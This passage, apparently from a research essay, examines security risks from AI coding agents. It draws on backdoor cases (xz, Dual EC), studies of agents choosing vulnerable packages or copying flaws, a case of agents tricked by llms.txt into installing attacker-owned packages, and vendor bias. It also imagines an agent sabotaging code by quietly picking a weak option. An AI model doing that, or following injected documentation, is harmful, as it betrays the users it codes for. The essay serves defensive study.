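Two smaller steps come closer. In June 2023 someone using the name Hans Jansen sent a patch to speed up part of the program. Collin and Jia Tan merged it, and it later gave the backdoor a place to attach. Cox says that the patch could have been an innocent optimisation by itself, and that it looked suspicious only when Jansen reappeared in 2024 to promote the backdoored version. The other step was a small typo in February 2024 that switched off an extra layer of protection. Collin's name is on that change, and Cox thinks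 he probably just missed the error. So an experienced maintainer seems to have let through an apparently sensible choice and a mistake that could be explained as an accident, both from people working against him. But the faster code did no damage alone, and Cox could not tell exactly what the typo was for.

We may learn more about trust from this case. Jia Tan had to do useful work for 14 months before being able to merge code without Collin. Users give a coding agent from a well-known company much of that trust on its first day, even if they still review its code.

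### Dual EC DRBG

A pseudorandom number generator turns a small amount of true randomness into many numbers that nobody should be able to predict. Programs use these numbers to make encryption keys, so someone who can predict them can often read the encrypted messages. In June 2006, NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a standard that included four generators, one of which was Dual EC DRBG. A developer could choose any of the four, and users would see no difference in how well the program encrypted and decrypted messages.

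Dual EC was an odd thing to choose. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was slightly biased, write Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*. The more serious problem was a pair of fixed values in the standard, P and Q. These are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. Suppose whoever supplied the values picked a secret number *d* and calculated

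*Q = d × P*

With *d* and a single output from the generator, that person could predict everything it produced afterwards. Nobody else could tell from P and Q whether anyone had kept *d*.

Dual EC fits the idea of an equivalent choice much better than xz does, because a program that followed the standard perfectly still contained the weakness. The program would pass ordinary tests, and a reviewer could read every line without finding a mistake, because the harm came from choosing this generator over the other three.

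The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied the design, although the standard listed only two NIST employees as its authors. One of them, John Kelsey, wrote in a draft that this kind of mathematics was at the limit of his competence and asked others for help, including "the NSA guys". In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, which means that a number like *d* had existed. Q could have been generated openly, but Johnson said that the NSA had vetoed the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

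Two people at the cryptography company Certicom had also worked out the attack by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the American standards committee they sat on. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to that committee the same year. According to Kelsey's later account, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow presented the possible backdoor at a public conference. NIST still kept the generator in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

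Reviewers had found the weakness in Dual EC and explained it publicly, but they could not prove that anyone had intended it, so the institution behind it had plausible deniability. Many cryptographers assumed that no one would use Dual EC after this criticism, and stopped worrying about it.

Dozens of commercial software libraries included the Dual EC generator, but its effect depended largely on whether it was on by default. In 2013 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, asked vendors about it. CERT/CC's *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013) lists nine vendors that included it but left it off unless a customer chose it. Only RSA Security had it on by default, in a library called BSAFE that other companies built into their own products. McAfee, which used BSAFE, reported that three of its products relied on Dual EC.

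Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator, which customers got unless they chose another. RSA denied the accusations, according to The Hacker News' *NIST Removes Dual_EC_DRBG Random Number Generator from Recommendations* (2014). Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* notes that RSA had not really kept the default secret. RSA also told CERT/CC that customers could switch to another generator in most of its libraries.

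News reports, rather than review of the software, prompted NIST to act against the generator. In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and *The New York Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 removed it from its draft guidance while keeping the other three. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and a "lack of public confidence", and did not accuse anyone of sabotage. As of March 2014, CERT/CC knew of no attack that had used the weakness.

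The NSA had to get its design past several standards bodies and, if Reuters was right, pay a supplier to promote it. A coding agent would have a much easier job, because it only has to select a weak option that already exists. If coding agents had existed in 2010, one might have used BSAFE with its default settings in a customer's program. A reviewer would probably have considered that reasonable, because the default generator was government-approved and came from a leading security company.

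However, a weak option that many people use is also easier to guard against than a disguised mistake, which can be different every time. Dual EC had a name, and its flaws were public by the end of 2007. From then on, an automated check against a list of discredited algorithms could have rejected any patch that openly selected it, regardless of who wrote the patch or why. BSAFE also used Dual EC by default, so to catch patches that relied on it without naming it, the check would have had to include the library's default settings. No list would have helped in 2005, because the few people who understood the problem had not yet made it public.

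## Do agents' everyday choices weaken software over time?

The products that relied on Dual EC were weak because of one choice among four approved generators. Coding agents routinely make similar choices, nearly always without anyone intending harm, and some of the choices are bad. Those errors probably add up. In 2025, agents picked package versions with publicly known flaws about one and a half times as often as people did, and in experiments with newer models, agents copied flaws from the surrounding code. However, both findings concern single patches. No study seems to have followed a real codebase through years of agents' work, so the case for a gradual decline still depends partly on assuming that errors in single patches accumulate.

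### Package versions with known flaws

Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 changes to projects' lists of packages. Agents made 53,277 of these changes, and people made the rest. Whenever a pull request added or updated a package, they looked up the new version in a public database of vulnerabilities. They counted only flaws that were already public when the pull request appeared, so an automatic check against the same database could have caught all of them.

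| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Changes to the list of packages | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those for which a safe version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of those that needed a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
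| Fixes minus vulnerable choices | −98 | +1,316 |

The agents' error rate was modestly higher than the human rate. At the human rate, they would have picked about 617 vulnerable versions instead of 924.

The vulnerable versions agents chose were also harder to repair. More than a third needed a major upgrade to reach a safe release, compared with about an eighth of those people chose. A major upgrade changes the first part of the version number, which indicates that the new release may break code written for the old one. The gap would make sense if agents were recalling old versions from their training data. However, the vulnerabilities people introduced were more often critical, the highest severity grade (23.3%, compared with 12.0% for agents).

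Agents look much worse in the bottom row of the table than in the error rates. Most of that difference comes from fixes, and the number of fixes depends on the task. If maintainers do the security upgrades themselves and give agents the new features, people will fix more flaws even if the agents are just as careful. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and there are signs that they did not. Human pull requests averaged almost ten changes to the list of packages, compared with 1.6 for agent pull requests. People introduced about ten vulnerable versions per hundred pull requests, and agents introduced fewer than three.

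The data are also old for this field. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, and Singla and colleagues used the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Agents opened these between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) counts 21,799 from OpenAI Codex, 4,970 from GitHub Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and only 459 from Claude Code. By Amplifying's count, most of agents' contributions on GitHub now come from Claude Code. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind all five agents, so the 2.46% rate is for early agents, mostly Codex, and today's rate could be quite different.

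*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that, in the same data, only 24.2% of the agents' pull requests received a formal review, and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. The developer who launched the agent may have read the others, but there is no record of a second person doing so, which matters for every argument that relies on review.

### How often agents add packages

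Twist and Zhang, who called agents "risk-conscious", used the same collection and got a more reassuring result. Of 26,760 agent pull requests in four programming languages, only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency. Agents specified a version for 75% of the packages they added. In earlier research on chatbots that wrote code without working in a project, versions came up in only about 9% of exchanges that involved a package.

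Both results can hold because the studies counted different things. Twist and Zhang counted pull requests and looked only at new packages. Singla and colleagues counted individual packages and included updates to packages that a project already had. The 345 pull requests that added any packages added 2,128 in total, about six each, partly because some set up entire new projects. An agent can therefore leave the package list unchanged in nearly every patch and still make many bad choices in the rest.

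A specified version may also be unsafe. An agent that specifies a two-year-old release follows good practice by Twist and Zhang's measure, but the software will keep any flaws in that release until somebody changes the version number. An agent that leaves the version open will often get the latest release, including any repairs made since. Specifying a version does prevent the software from changing without warning.

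These differences don't fully explain the gap between the studies' results. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply that agents added about 24,000 packages, eleven times as many as Twist and Zhang found. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, which accounts for some of the gap, but neither paper explains the rest. Twist and Zhang's figure may be too low, at least for TypeScript and JavaScript, where they found new packages in just nine of 7,480 pull requests. They searched fragments of files for typical patterns, which they acknowledge can miss unusual cases.

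Many of the new packages that agents added were for testing and other development work, which is more useful to know than the exact rate. Such packages often don't end up in the product that customers use. This limits the damage from a bad choice, except to the developer whose machine runs the package.

### Packages that nobody owned

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Pandex reported that agents were installing packages whose names had been unregistered until recently. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which contains a short product description and installation instructions for AI agents. Some of these files name packages that do not exist, because of a typo, a name change or an abandoned project. The first person to register one of these names can then choose what agents install when they follow the instructions.

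The researchers registered some of the names themselves and published packages that only reported back when installed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* says the first report arrived after four minutes. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* says it took less than an hour and that a few dozen more followed. Tom's Hardware gives 237 faulty references in 8,565 files, while TechRadar gives 120 affected sites and 8,265 files, from a search of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The figure of 237 seems to include references that were merely out of date. In one case, the researchers found that an attacker had already used the same method with real malware.

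The agents in these cases followed a company's own documentation, which is what most developers would want them to do. People make the same mistake. In July 2025 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen typed a command from a database tool's official instructions and found that the package it named did not exist (Eriksen, in *npx Confusion*). If someone had registered the name, Eriksen would have seen a request to confirm the installation and agreed to it, because "Everyone does". Eriksen's employer, Aikido, then registered 128 such names that official documentation told developers to run, and counted 121,000 downloads in seven months. Download counts can include automated copying, so the number of people at risk was probably smaller.

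So the fault starts in the documentation, and the human check that agents remove offered little protection. Agents do make the problem worse in one way, by reading and acting on far more documentation than any developer would. Reviewing the patch comes too late to help.

### Copying flaws from existing code

Weaknesses can also build up in the code that agents write themselves. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents the same tasks several times, changing only how secure the existing code was.

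In the first experiment, the agent had to build the server side of a web application in a folder beside up to five finished applications. It did not need those applications for the task, and the instructions didn't mention them. In some runs the neighbouring applications were secure, in others they contained the kinds of flaws that the new application could also have, and in a third set there were no neighbouring applications. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted 96 tasks three times under each condition. An attempt succeeded only if the application worked and withstood a set of prepared attacks.

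Insecure neighbouring code lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbouring code, while secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4 points. Neither effect is large, but the agents had no reason to use the neighbouring code.

The second experiment used real open-source projects written in C and C++. The researchers removed a piece of code where a known memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. In each of 20 pairs of tasks, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers also added two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell the most, from 91% to 42%.

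The 3.4-point and 35.4-point figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is the drop from a baseline with no surrounding code and the second is the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code. The secure-insecure gap for the web applications is 7.8 points. The remaining difference may be because the agents needed the existing code more in the C and C++ projects, where they couldn't do the task without reading it.

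The 35-point drop in insecure surroundings doesn't measure the effect on everyday work, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose places where a programmer had already made a serious mistake and similar code existed nearby to copy. Of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities they started with, 253 passed their automatic filters, and they then checked about 50 by hand and kept 20. When the neighbouring applications had flaws of a kind that the new application couldn't have, its security barely changed, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

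Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap in the C and C++ projects grew to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. This is awkward because maintainers usually want agents to follow existing conventions, and Claude Code's standing instructions already include this. Telling agents to be careful with existing code, or reminding them to follow good security practice, reduced the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, though, the warning about existing code also made agents benefit less from secure neighbouring code, apparently because they relied less on all existing code, whether secure or not.

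An inability to recognize insecure code explains only a minority of these flaws. The researchers took insecure code that three of the models had just written and asked each model, in the same conversation, whether it had any bugs. The models identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the models answered in 76.5% of cases that they were following another part of the project, which had a similar flaw. Unprompted warnings about the flaw were rare, appearing with 11.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's insecure patches, 5.9% of Claude Opus 5's, and none of the other three models'.

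Asking an agent to check its own work therefore takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but how worthwhile depends on how often the agent raises false alarms. People would soon stop reading its reports if it raised one on every second patch. The experiment did not measure this rate. Vague warnings didn't count as successes, but the researchers put the question only to models that had written a flaw, so nobody knows how often the same models would report serious bugs in sound code.

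Copied flaws could create a worrying cycle in which each copy becomes another example for the next patch to follow. This could happen whether the original flaw came from a hurried programmer, a weaker model or somebody who planted it deliberately. Sun and colleagues tested only one step of this cycle, but they point out that the least careful contributor could end up setting the standard for everyone else's agents.

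### How small error rates add up

Suppose a team merges 1,000 patches, and each has a 1% chance of leaving a flaw after review. The expected number of flaws is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%*

Each patch was 99% likely to be fine, but across so many patches, the codebase almost certainly has a flaw. Human programmers with the same error rate would almost certainly introduce one too, but they would take longer.

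Teams also repair flaws, so the total does not have to keep rising. Suppose the team merges 1,000 patches a month, which add ten flaws, and each month repairs 5% of the flaws still in the code. The total will level off at 200, where ten repairs a month balance the ten new flaws. With eight times as many patches and the same rates of error and repair, it will level off at 1,600. If the team still has time for only ten repairs a month, the total will keep rising.

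Copying makes this worse. If agents write three new copies a month for every 100 flaws in the code, the original team's total levels off at 500 instead of 200. At five copies a month per 100 flaws, copying cancels out all the repairs, and the total grows indefinitely. Nobody has measured this copying rate in a working codebase. The experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that it is above zero, but the outcome depends on whether it is closer to 0.05% a month, which would barely raise the total, or to 5%, which would keep the total from levelling off.

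The calculations so far treat flaws in different patches as independent. That is a poor assumption if one model writes all the patches, because whatever causes a mistake in one patch will tend to cause it in similar ones. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the model has a blind spot that spoils one patch in ten, and a 90% chance that it makes no mistakes. The expected number of flaws in 1,000 patches is still 10, but the team will probably have none, and if it has any, it will have about 100. The chance of at least one flaw is 10%, whereas it would be near certainty if the flaws were independent.

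That may even be an improvement for a single company, but it is more dangerous for everyone together. The companies that use the model either all have the blind spot or all lack it, so one attack could work on all of them.

Correlated errors are easier to find, however. If the blind spot exists, experts who thoroughly check 50 patches have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one example, and they can then search for the others. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, the same check would find a flaw only about 40% of the time, and finding one would help little in locating the next. This advantage disappears if the checker is the same model and shares the blind spot.

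Real agents are somewhere between these two cases. Twist and Zhang found that agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, more variety than earlier research on language models had suggested, so an attacker could not count on finding the same package everywhere. But in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), two agents running models from different companies made the same kind of mistake every time. On tasks for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests and other jobs automatically, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each wrote an outdated version in all 30 of their runs.

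### Enforced version checks

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to stop this. It uses a hook, a command that the agent's software runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides. When the agent is about to write a package version into the project's files, YUL looks up the latest release. If the agent's version is older or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the edit and returns a correction, and the agent has to try again.

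The researchers tested it on 60 tasks from six package systems. Each task described a feature, such as a script for heavy numerical work, and let the agent choose the packages. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran in OpenCode, another coding agent. Each model did every task three times with YUL and three times without it. The percentages exclude runs in which the agent never used the task's intended package.

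| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated versions without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| in GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| in Maven, a package system for Java | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| in Python and JavaScript packages | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| Outdated versions that YUL corrected | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The row of zeros suggests that having agents look up current versions would be a simpler remedy for part of the problem. In Python and JavaScript, agents mostly used the standard installation commands, which fetch the latest release by default. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote versions from memory. In Maven, Opus usually looked up the current version first, while DeepSeek did so less than half the time. Any developer's agent would need less correction if it looked up versions.

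Sharma and colleagues argue that prompting is a weak alternative to enforcement. The Open Source Security Foundation advises developers to tell an agent to prefer the latest stable release, but a model can ignore that instruction. In one run, DeepSeek saw the latest version of a database package and still picked an older one "for predictability". The argument is plausible and fits the finding that security reminders reduced the copying of flaws but didn't end it. But the tests of YUL included no runs that used such a prompt without the hook, so they don't show how much enforcement adds to a well-worded instruction.

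In 11 runs, enforcement also led DeepSeek to suspect that the correction was an attacker's instruction planted in the tool's output. The model's training data ended before some of the releases that YUL recommended. It usually accepted the correction after checking, but in two runs it refused. Opus never objected, perhaps because Claude Code tells the model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. DeepSeek's suspicion was wrong here, but it is a good habit in an agent that reads strangers' documentation, and it would be worth preserving in training.

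An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, so the 29% and 39% are not comparable with the 2.46% that Singla and colleagues found. Most of the outdated versions may have been harmless, and some were sensible choices because they worked with older software on the machine. People also use outdated versions. An industry report cited by Sharma and colleagues found that the typical package in working services was 278 days behind its latest major version.

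The latest version is not always the safest either. For about a month in early 2024, the latest release of xz Utils contained a backdoor, and a team that required the newest release would have installed it. Some teams wait several days before accepting any update, which gives others time to notice such an attack but leaves known flaws open for longer. A check that rejected both versions with publicly known flaws and releases only a few days old would reduce both risks. It would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and somebody would have to decide which fixes were urgent.

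YUL does reject packages that do not exist, including those whose names a model invented. It would not have stopped the packages that Pandex registered, because they existed by the time the agents installed them, and the latest release was whatever their new owner had published. Other tools check each package against a database of known malware before installing it, but a package that went online four minutes ago is unlikely to be listed.

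### Approved lists and audits

A list of approved packages would deal with that case. Someone at the company examines each package once, and an automatic check rejects any patch that uses a package not on the list. The agent can still follow bad documentation, but if the same rule applies to installation commands, it cannot install an unapproved package that the documentation recommends.

Packages get onto such a list because of their past record, and xz Utils would have been on almost every company's list. Approval also doesn't protect a company if an attacker can publish under an approved name. In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described a weakness at npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, that had exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads. A list that names packages but not versions also lets through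 nearly everything that Singla and colleagues counted, because the fault was usually in the version. If agents prefer particular vendors that are on the list, the list won't correct that preference.

Strict lists can also do harm, because an agent that may not add a package will often write the code itself, which is worse for some jobs. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that takes this into account, though it has no results yet. In one task, the agent has to verify a cryptographic signature, and it passes if it uses an approved cryptography package and fails if it writes its own implementation. In another, the project already contains a suitable package, and the agent fails if it adds a second one. Agents would do each task with and without the company's rules in the prompt, which would separate the ability to follow a rule from the ability to choose well without one.

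Version checks and lists apply only to new patches, but an audit of the whole codebase can reduce the number of flaws already in the code. It can also reveal patterns, such as the same missing check in 40 places. Sun and colleagues advise developers to repair existing flaws before giving an agent new tasks, so that it has fewer flaws to copy. If copying is common, each repair also prevents some later flaws, so auditing early is more useful than auditing late.

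Agents could do much of this work, but they would not find everything. Suppose an audit of the codebase with 200 flaws finds 70% of them, roughly the rate at which the models found their own mistakes. That is optimistic, because those models only had to check a few lines they had just written. The audit leaves 60 flaws, which agents can go on copying. A second audit would reduce the 60 to 18 if its errors were independent of the first's, but a model that misses the same kinds of flaws might find nothing new. Using another company's model should help only where its mistakes differ from the first model's, and in GitHub Actions, Opus and DeepSeek were wrong in exactly the same runs.

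## Do agents' choices create lock-in?

An agent restricted to approved packages can still keep choosing the same vendor, and models do favour some vendors over others. Some favour the company that made them, and most of those do so more strongly when they work as agents. It is less certain that this creates lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that would be costly to end. No study seems to have followed a company as it tried to leave a vendor that an agent had picked.

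### How dependence builds up

Suppose the agent that builds the weekly sales email picks the cloud vendor's email service. Its first patch calls the service in one place. The next patch adds password-reset emails in the same way. A later one stores delivery records in the vendor's own format, and another starts a follow-up job whenever the vendor reports a bounced message. After two years the program calls the service in 40 places, and some of its data is of little use without the vendor's tools. Reviewers were right to approve each patch, because each used the service that the project already had.

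*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites cloud computing research that found the same mechanisms: proprietary interfaces and software that is hard to move. These let the vendor charge more. If leaving would now take $60,000 of work, a company that plans three years ahead will accept a price rise of nearly $20,000 a year. After the first patch, when leaving might have cost $1,500, it would have accepted a rise of only $500 a year.

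Agents readily follow the choices made in nearby code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents tasks with two equally good solutions, such as returning a record's number as a numeral or as text. In a project with no relevant examples, the agents nearly always made the same choice. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. Agents followed three examples 96% of the time when the examples were in the part of the program being extended, but only 4% of the time when they were in a neighbouring part.

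The choices in the experiment were small matters of style, so the results only suggest how agents would choose vendors. If agents choose vendors the same way, their own preferences matter mainly at the start of a project, and later patches repeat the first choice whether or not it was good.

### Favourite vendors

The first large study of provider bias tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 30 application scenarios such as speech recognition and payment processing. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, measured how unevenly each model spread its choices, using the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

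*G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)*

Here *n* is the number of providers and *xᵢ* is how often the model used provider *i*, with providers ordered from least to most used. The index is 0 if a model uses every provider equally often. If it uses only one of five providers, the index is 0.8, and this maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of providers grows. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. In speech recognition, nearly 79% of the programs used Google's service.

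A Google model that always chose Amazon would score the same as one that always chose Google, so a high score doesn't show which company a model favours.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models code that already used a particular service and asked them to debug it, translate it into another programming language, or change it in some other way. The models replaced the user's service with another provider's in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Replacements were most common in translation and debugging, and rare (0.3%) when the user asked for a new feature or more tests. The study grew out of a case in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced a free speech tool with Google's paid service when asked to fix a bug.

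Two per cent is a low rate, but the user had already made these decisions, and 87% of the participants in an accompanying survey did not notice the change. Many of the replacements may have been a side effect of careless rewriting rather than favouritism, since they went to a wide range of providers and Google received only 14.9% of them. The models were also answering single prompts, and an agent that has to keep a whole project working might replace services less often.

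### Do models favour their own makers?

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, looked at whom the models favour. They define vertical integration bias as a model's tendency to favour the services of a company it is affiliated with when comparable alternatives exist. (In economics, a vertically integrated company owns several stages of production. Here it supplies both the model that writes the code and the service that the code uses.)

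Their benchmark, VIBench, has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, for instance to store files, translate text or manage logins. In each, several large providers offer a documented service that would do the job. The researchers tested ten models affiliated with Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or Microsoft and OpenAI, which they treated as one provider because of the companies' partnership. They also tested three controls with no known tie to any of these providers: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. For each scenario they calculated

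*bias = model's use of its affiliated provider − controls' average use of that provider*

and then averaged over the scenarios, weighting each by its number of outputs. A program that used two providers counted half for each.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its single answers. The controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%, so the bias is 18.8 percentage points.

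Without the controls, the whole 47% might look like loyalty to Google, but unaffiliated models choose Google more than half as often. GPT-5.4 is a clearer case. It used Microsoft's and OpenAI's services more than any other provider's, at 27.7%, but the controls used them almost as much, at 27.2%. Raw rates can also hide a bias. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM only 3.2% of the time and Google 41.7%, but the controls hardly ever chose IBM, so the model does have a small bias toward it.

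In the agent tests, each model built a program of ten files. Four files matched the tasks from the single answers, and another four did unrelated jobs for which the model could have picked any provider. The last column of the table gives the share of these unrelated files that used the affiliated provider, counting only programs whose first file also used it.

| Model | Affiliated provider | Bias in single answers (points) | Bias as an agent (points) | Unrelated files that kept the provider |
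|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 | 51.2% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 | 66.1% |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
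| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 | 77.8% (9 programs) |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 | 14.3% (7 programs) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

In single answers, six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, and two had a statistically significant bias against it. When the researchers tested seven models as agents, all seven favoured their own provider, six of them more than they had in single answers.

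It isn't clear why agents are more biased. They may pick one provider for the whole project because they can see all of it. To test this, the researchers had three models write all ten files in a single answer, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43% of the matched files, compared with 79% as an agent, and Nova Pro used Amazon in 23%, compared with 70%. GPT-5.4 Mini's choices changed little. So for two of the three models, something about working step by step with tools increased the bias.

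The last column is the most relevant to lock-in. In one scenario, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all chose Amazon to store a program's logs. Nova Pro also used Amazon for summaries, search, translation and content checks, while the two controls used other companies for those jobs.

Staying with one vendor can be good engineering, since it means one bill and fewer access keys to protect. The controls also stayed with one vendor, but four of the five models that could be compared with them did so 30 to 47 percentage points more often. In a further test, the researchers chose the provider for the first file. Later files used the same provider 78% of the time when it was the model's own and 50% of the time when it was a competitor. Consistency therefore explains part of the effect, and a preference for the model's own provider seems to explain the rest.

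These figures are fairly sensitive to the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in single answers varies from 13 to 28 points depending on the controls, but never disappears. When the prompt listed the possible providers, agents chose their own provider 67% of the time if it came first and 30% if it came last. That difference is about as large as the biggest bias in the table, so a company that gives its agent a list of approved vendors could accidentally steer its choices by the order of the list.

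Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and VIBench did not include Claude.

### What Claude Code picks

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports a separate test of Claude Code, without unaffiliated controls. The test used three Claude models and 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. The requests covered 20 categories of tool and never named a product. An identifiable main choice appeared in 2,073 of the responses.

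The most common choice was no product at all. In 252 cases (12%), Claude Code wrote its own solution. That total combines 12 categories, however, while each product competes in only one or two. Within some categories a single product took nearly everything:

| Category | Most common choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests and builds automatically | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
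| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Switching features on and off | Custom code | 69% |
| Logins | Custom code | 48% |

For hosting, the agent chose Vercel in every JavaScript project and never made a traditional cloud provider its main choice. Anthropic, which made the model, owns none of the leading products, so a simple bias toward the company's own products does not explain these preferences.

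Ong and Vikati had Claude Code extract the choices from its own responses, which could have introduced errors. Their firm, Amplifying (2026), also sells vendors such measurements and advice on improving the results.

### Popularity, quality or steering?

VIBench found some favouritism towards models' own makers, but popularity looks like the larger influence, and it leads rival models to the same products. For example, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google in 45% of its single answers and Amazon in only 12%.

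Strong preferences also form where nobody stands to gain from them. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Zhang et al., Findings of ACL 2026) tested eight older models. In up to 45% of cases, the models used NumPy, a free package for numerical work, when the task didn't require it and the reference solution didn't use it. The prompts asked for an outside package, which may have encouraged this, but other wordings produced similar preferences. For five projects that needed high performance, such as a fast trading platform, the models chose Python, a slow language, 58% of the time and never chose Rust, which is much faster. The most likely reason is that the training data contained a lot of Python and NumPy.

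Popularity is not the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Microsoft's Azure 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the cloud hosting code written by the models they tested used it. Market share may be a poor guide to how often a tool appears in training data, since large companies keep much of their code private. Good documentation and quality could also matter, and Ong and Vikati concede that they cannot separate the effect of quality from that of frequency in training data. But they also found that, in the same JavaScript project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the database tool Prisma 79% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 never chose it. This counts against quality as the explanation, since Prisma is very unlikely to have become that much worse between the two models.

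A model might favour its maker's products without any intent by the company, because companies have plenty of their own manuals and sample code to train on. The case for deliberate steering is weak so far. If Amazon had set out to promote its cloud, it presumably would not have released Nova-2 Lite, which used Amazon less than half as often as the controls did. Catal and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of intent.

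Better evidence could separate these explanations. Engineers could compare finished programs for cost and reliability without knowing which one the model chose. If the chosen one did no better, quality would not explain the choice. Researchers could also invent services with equally good documentation and vary only the company's name. A model that still chose its maker's name more often would be responding to the brand. Steering is harder to establish from outside, even with statistical tests. The most direct evidence would be the developer's training records and a comparison of the model before and after each stage of training. If the preference appeared only in a late stage, something the developer did at that stage caused it, perhaps by accident.

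Acquisitions offer a natural experiment for testing whether agents favor their developers' products. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes tools for testing new features, in 2025. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex recommended Statsig 27% of the time, while Claude Code never picked it. This is suggestive, but it is only one product, and Codex may have favored Statsig before the purchase. Testing OpenAI's models from before and after the deal, alongside other companies' models from the same periods, would show whether the preference changed after the acquisition.

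### Building instead of buying

Agents often avoid vendors, which is the best evidence against a general drift into lock-in. Claude Code and Codex had the same favourite in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Claude Code also wrote its own login solution every time in the Python project.

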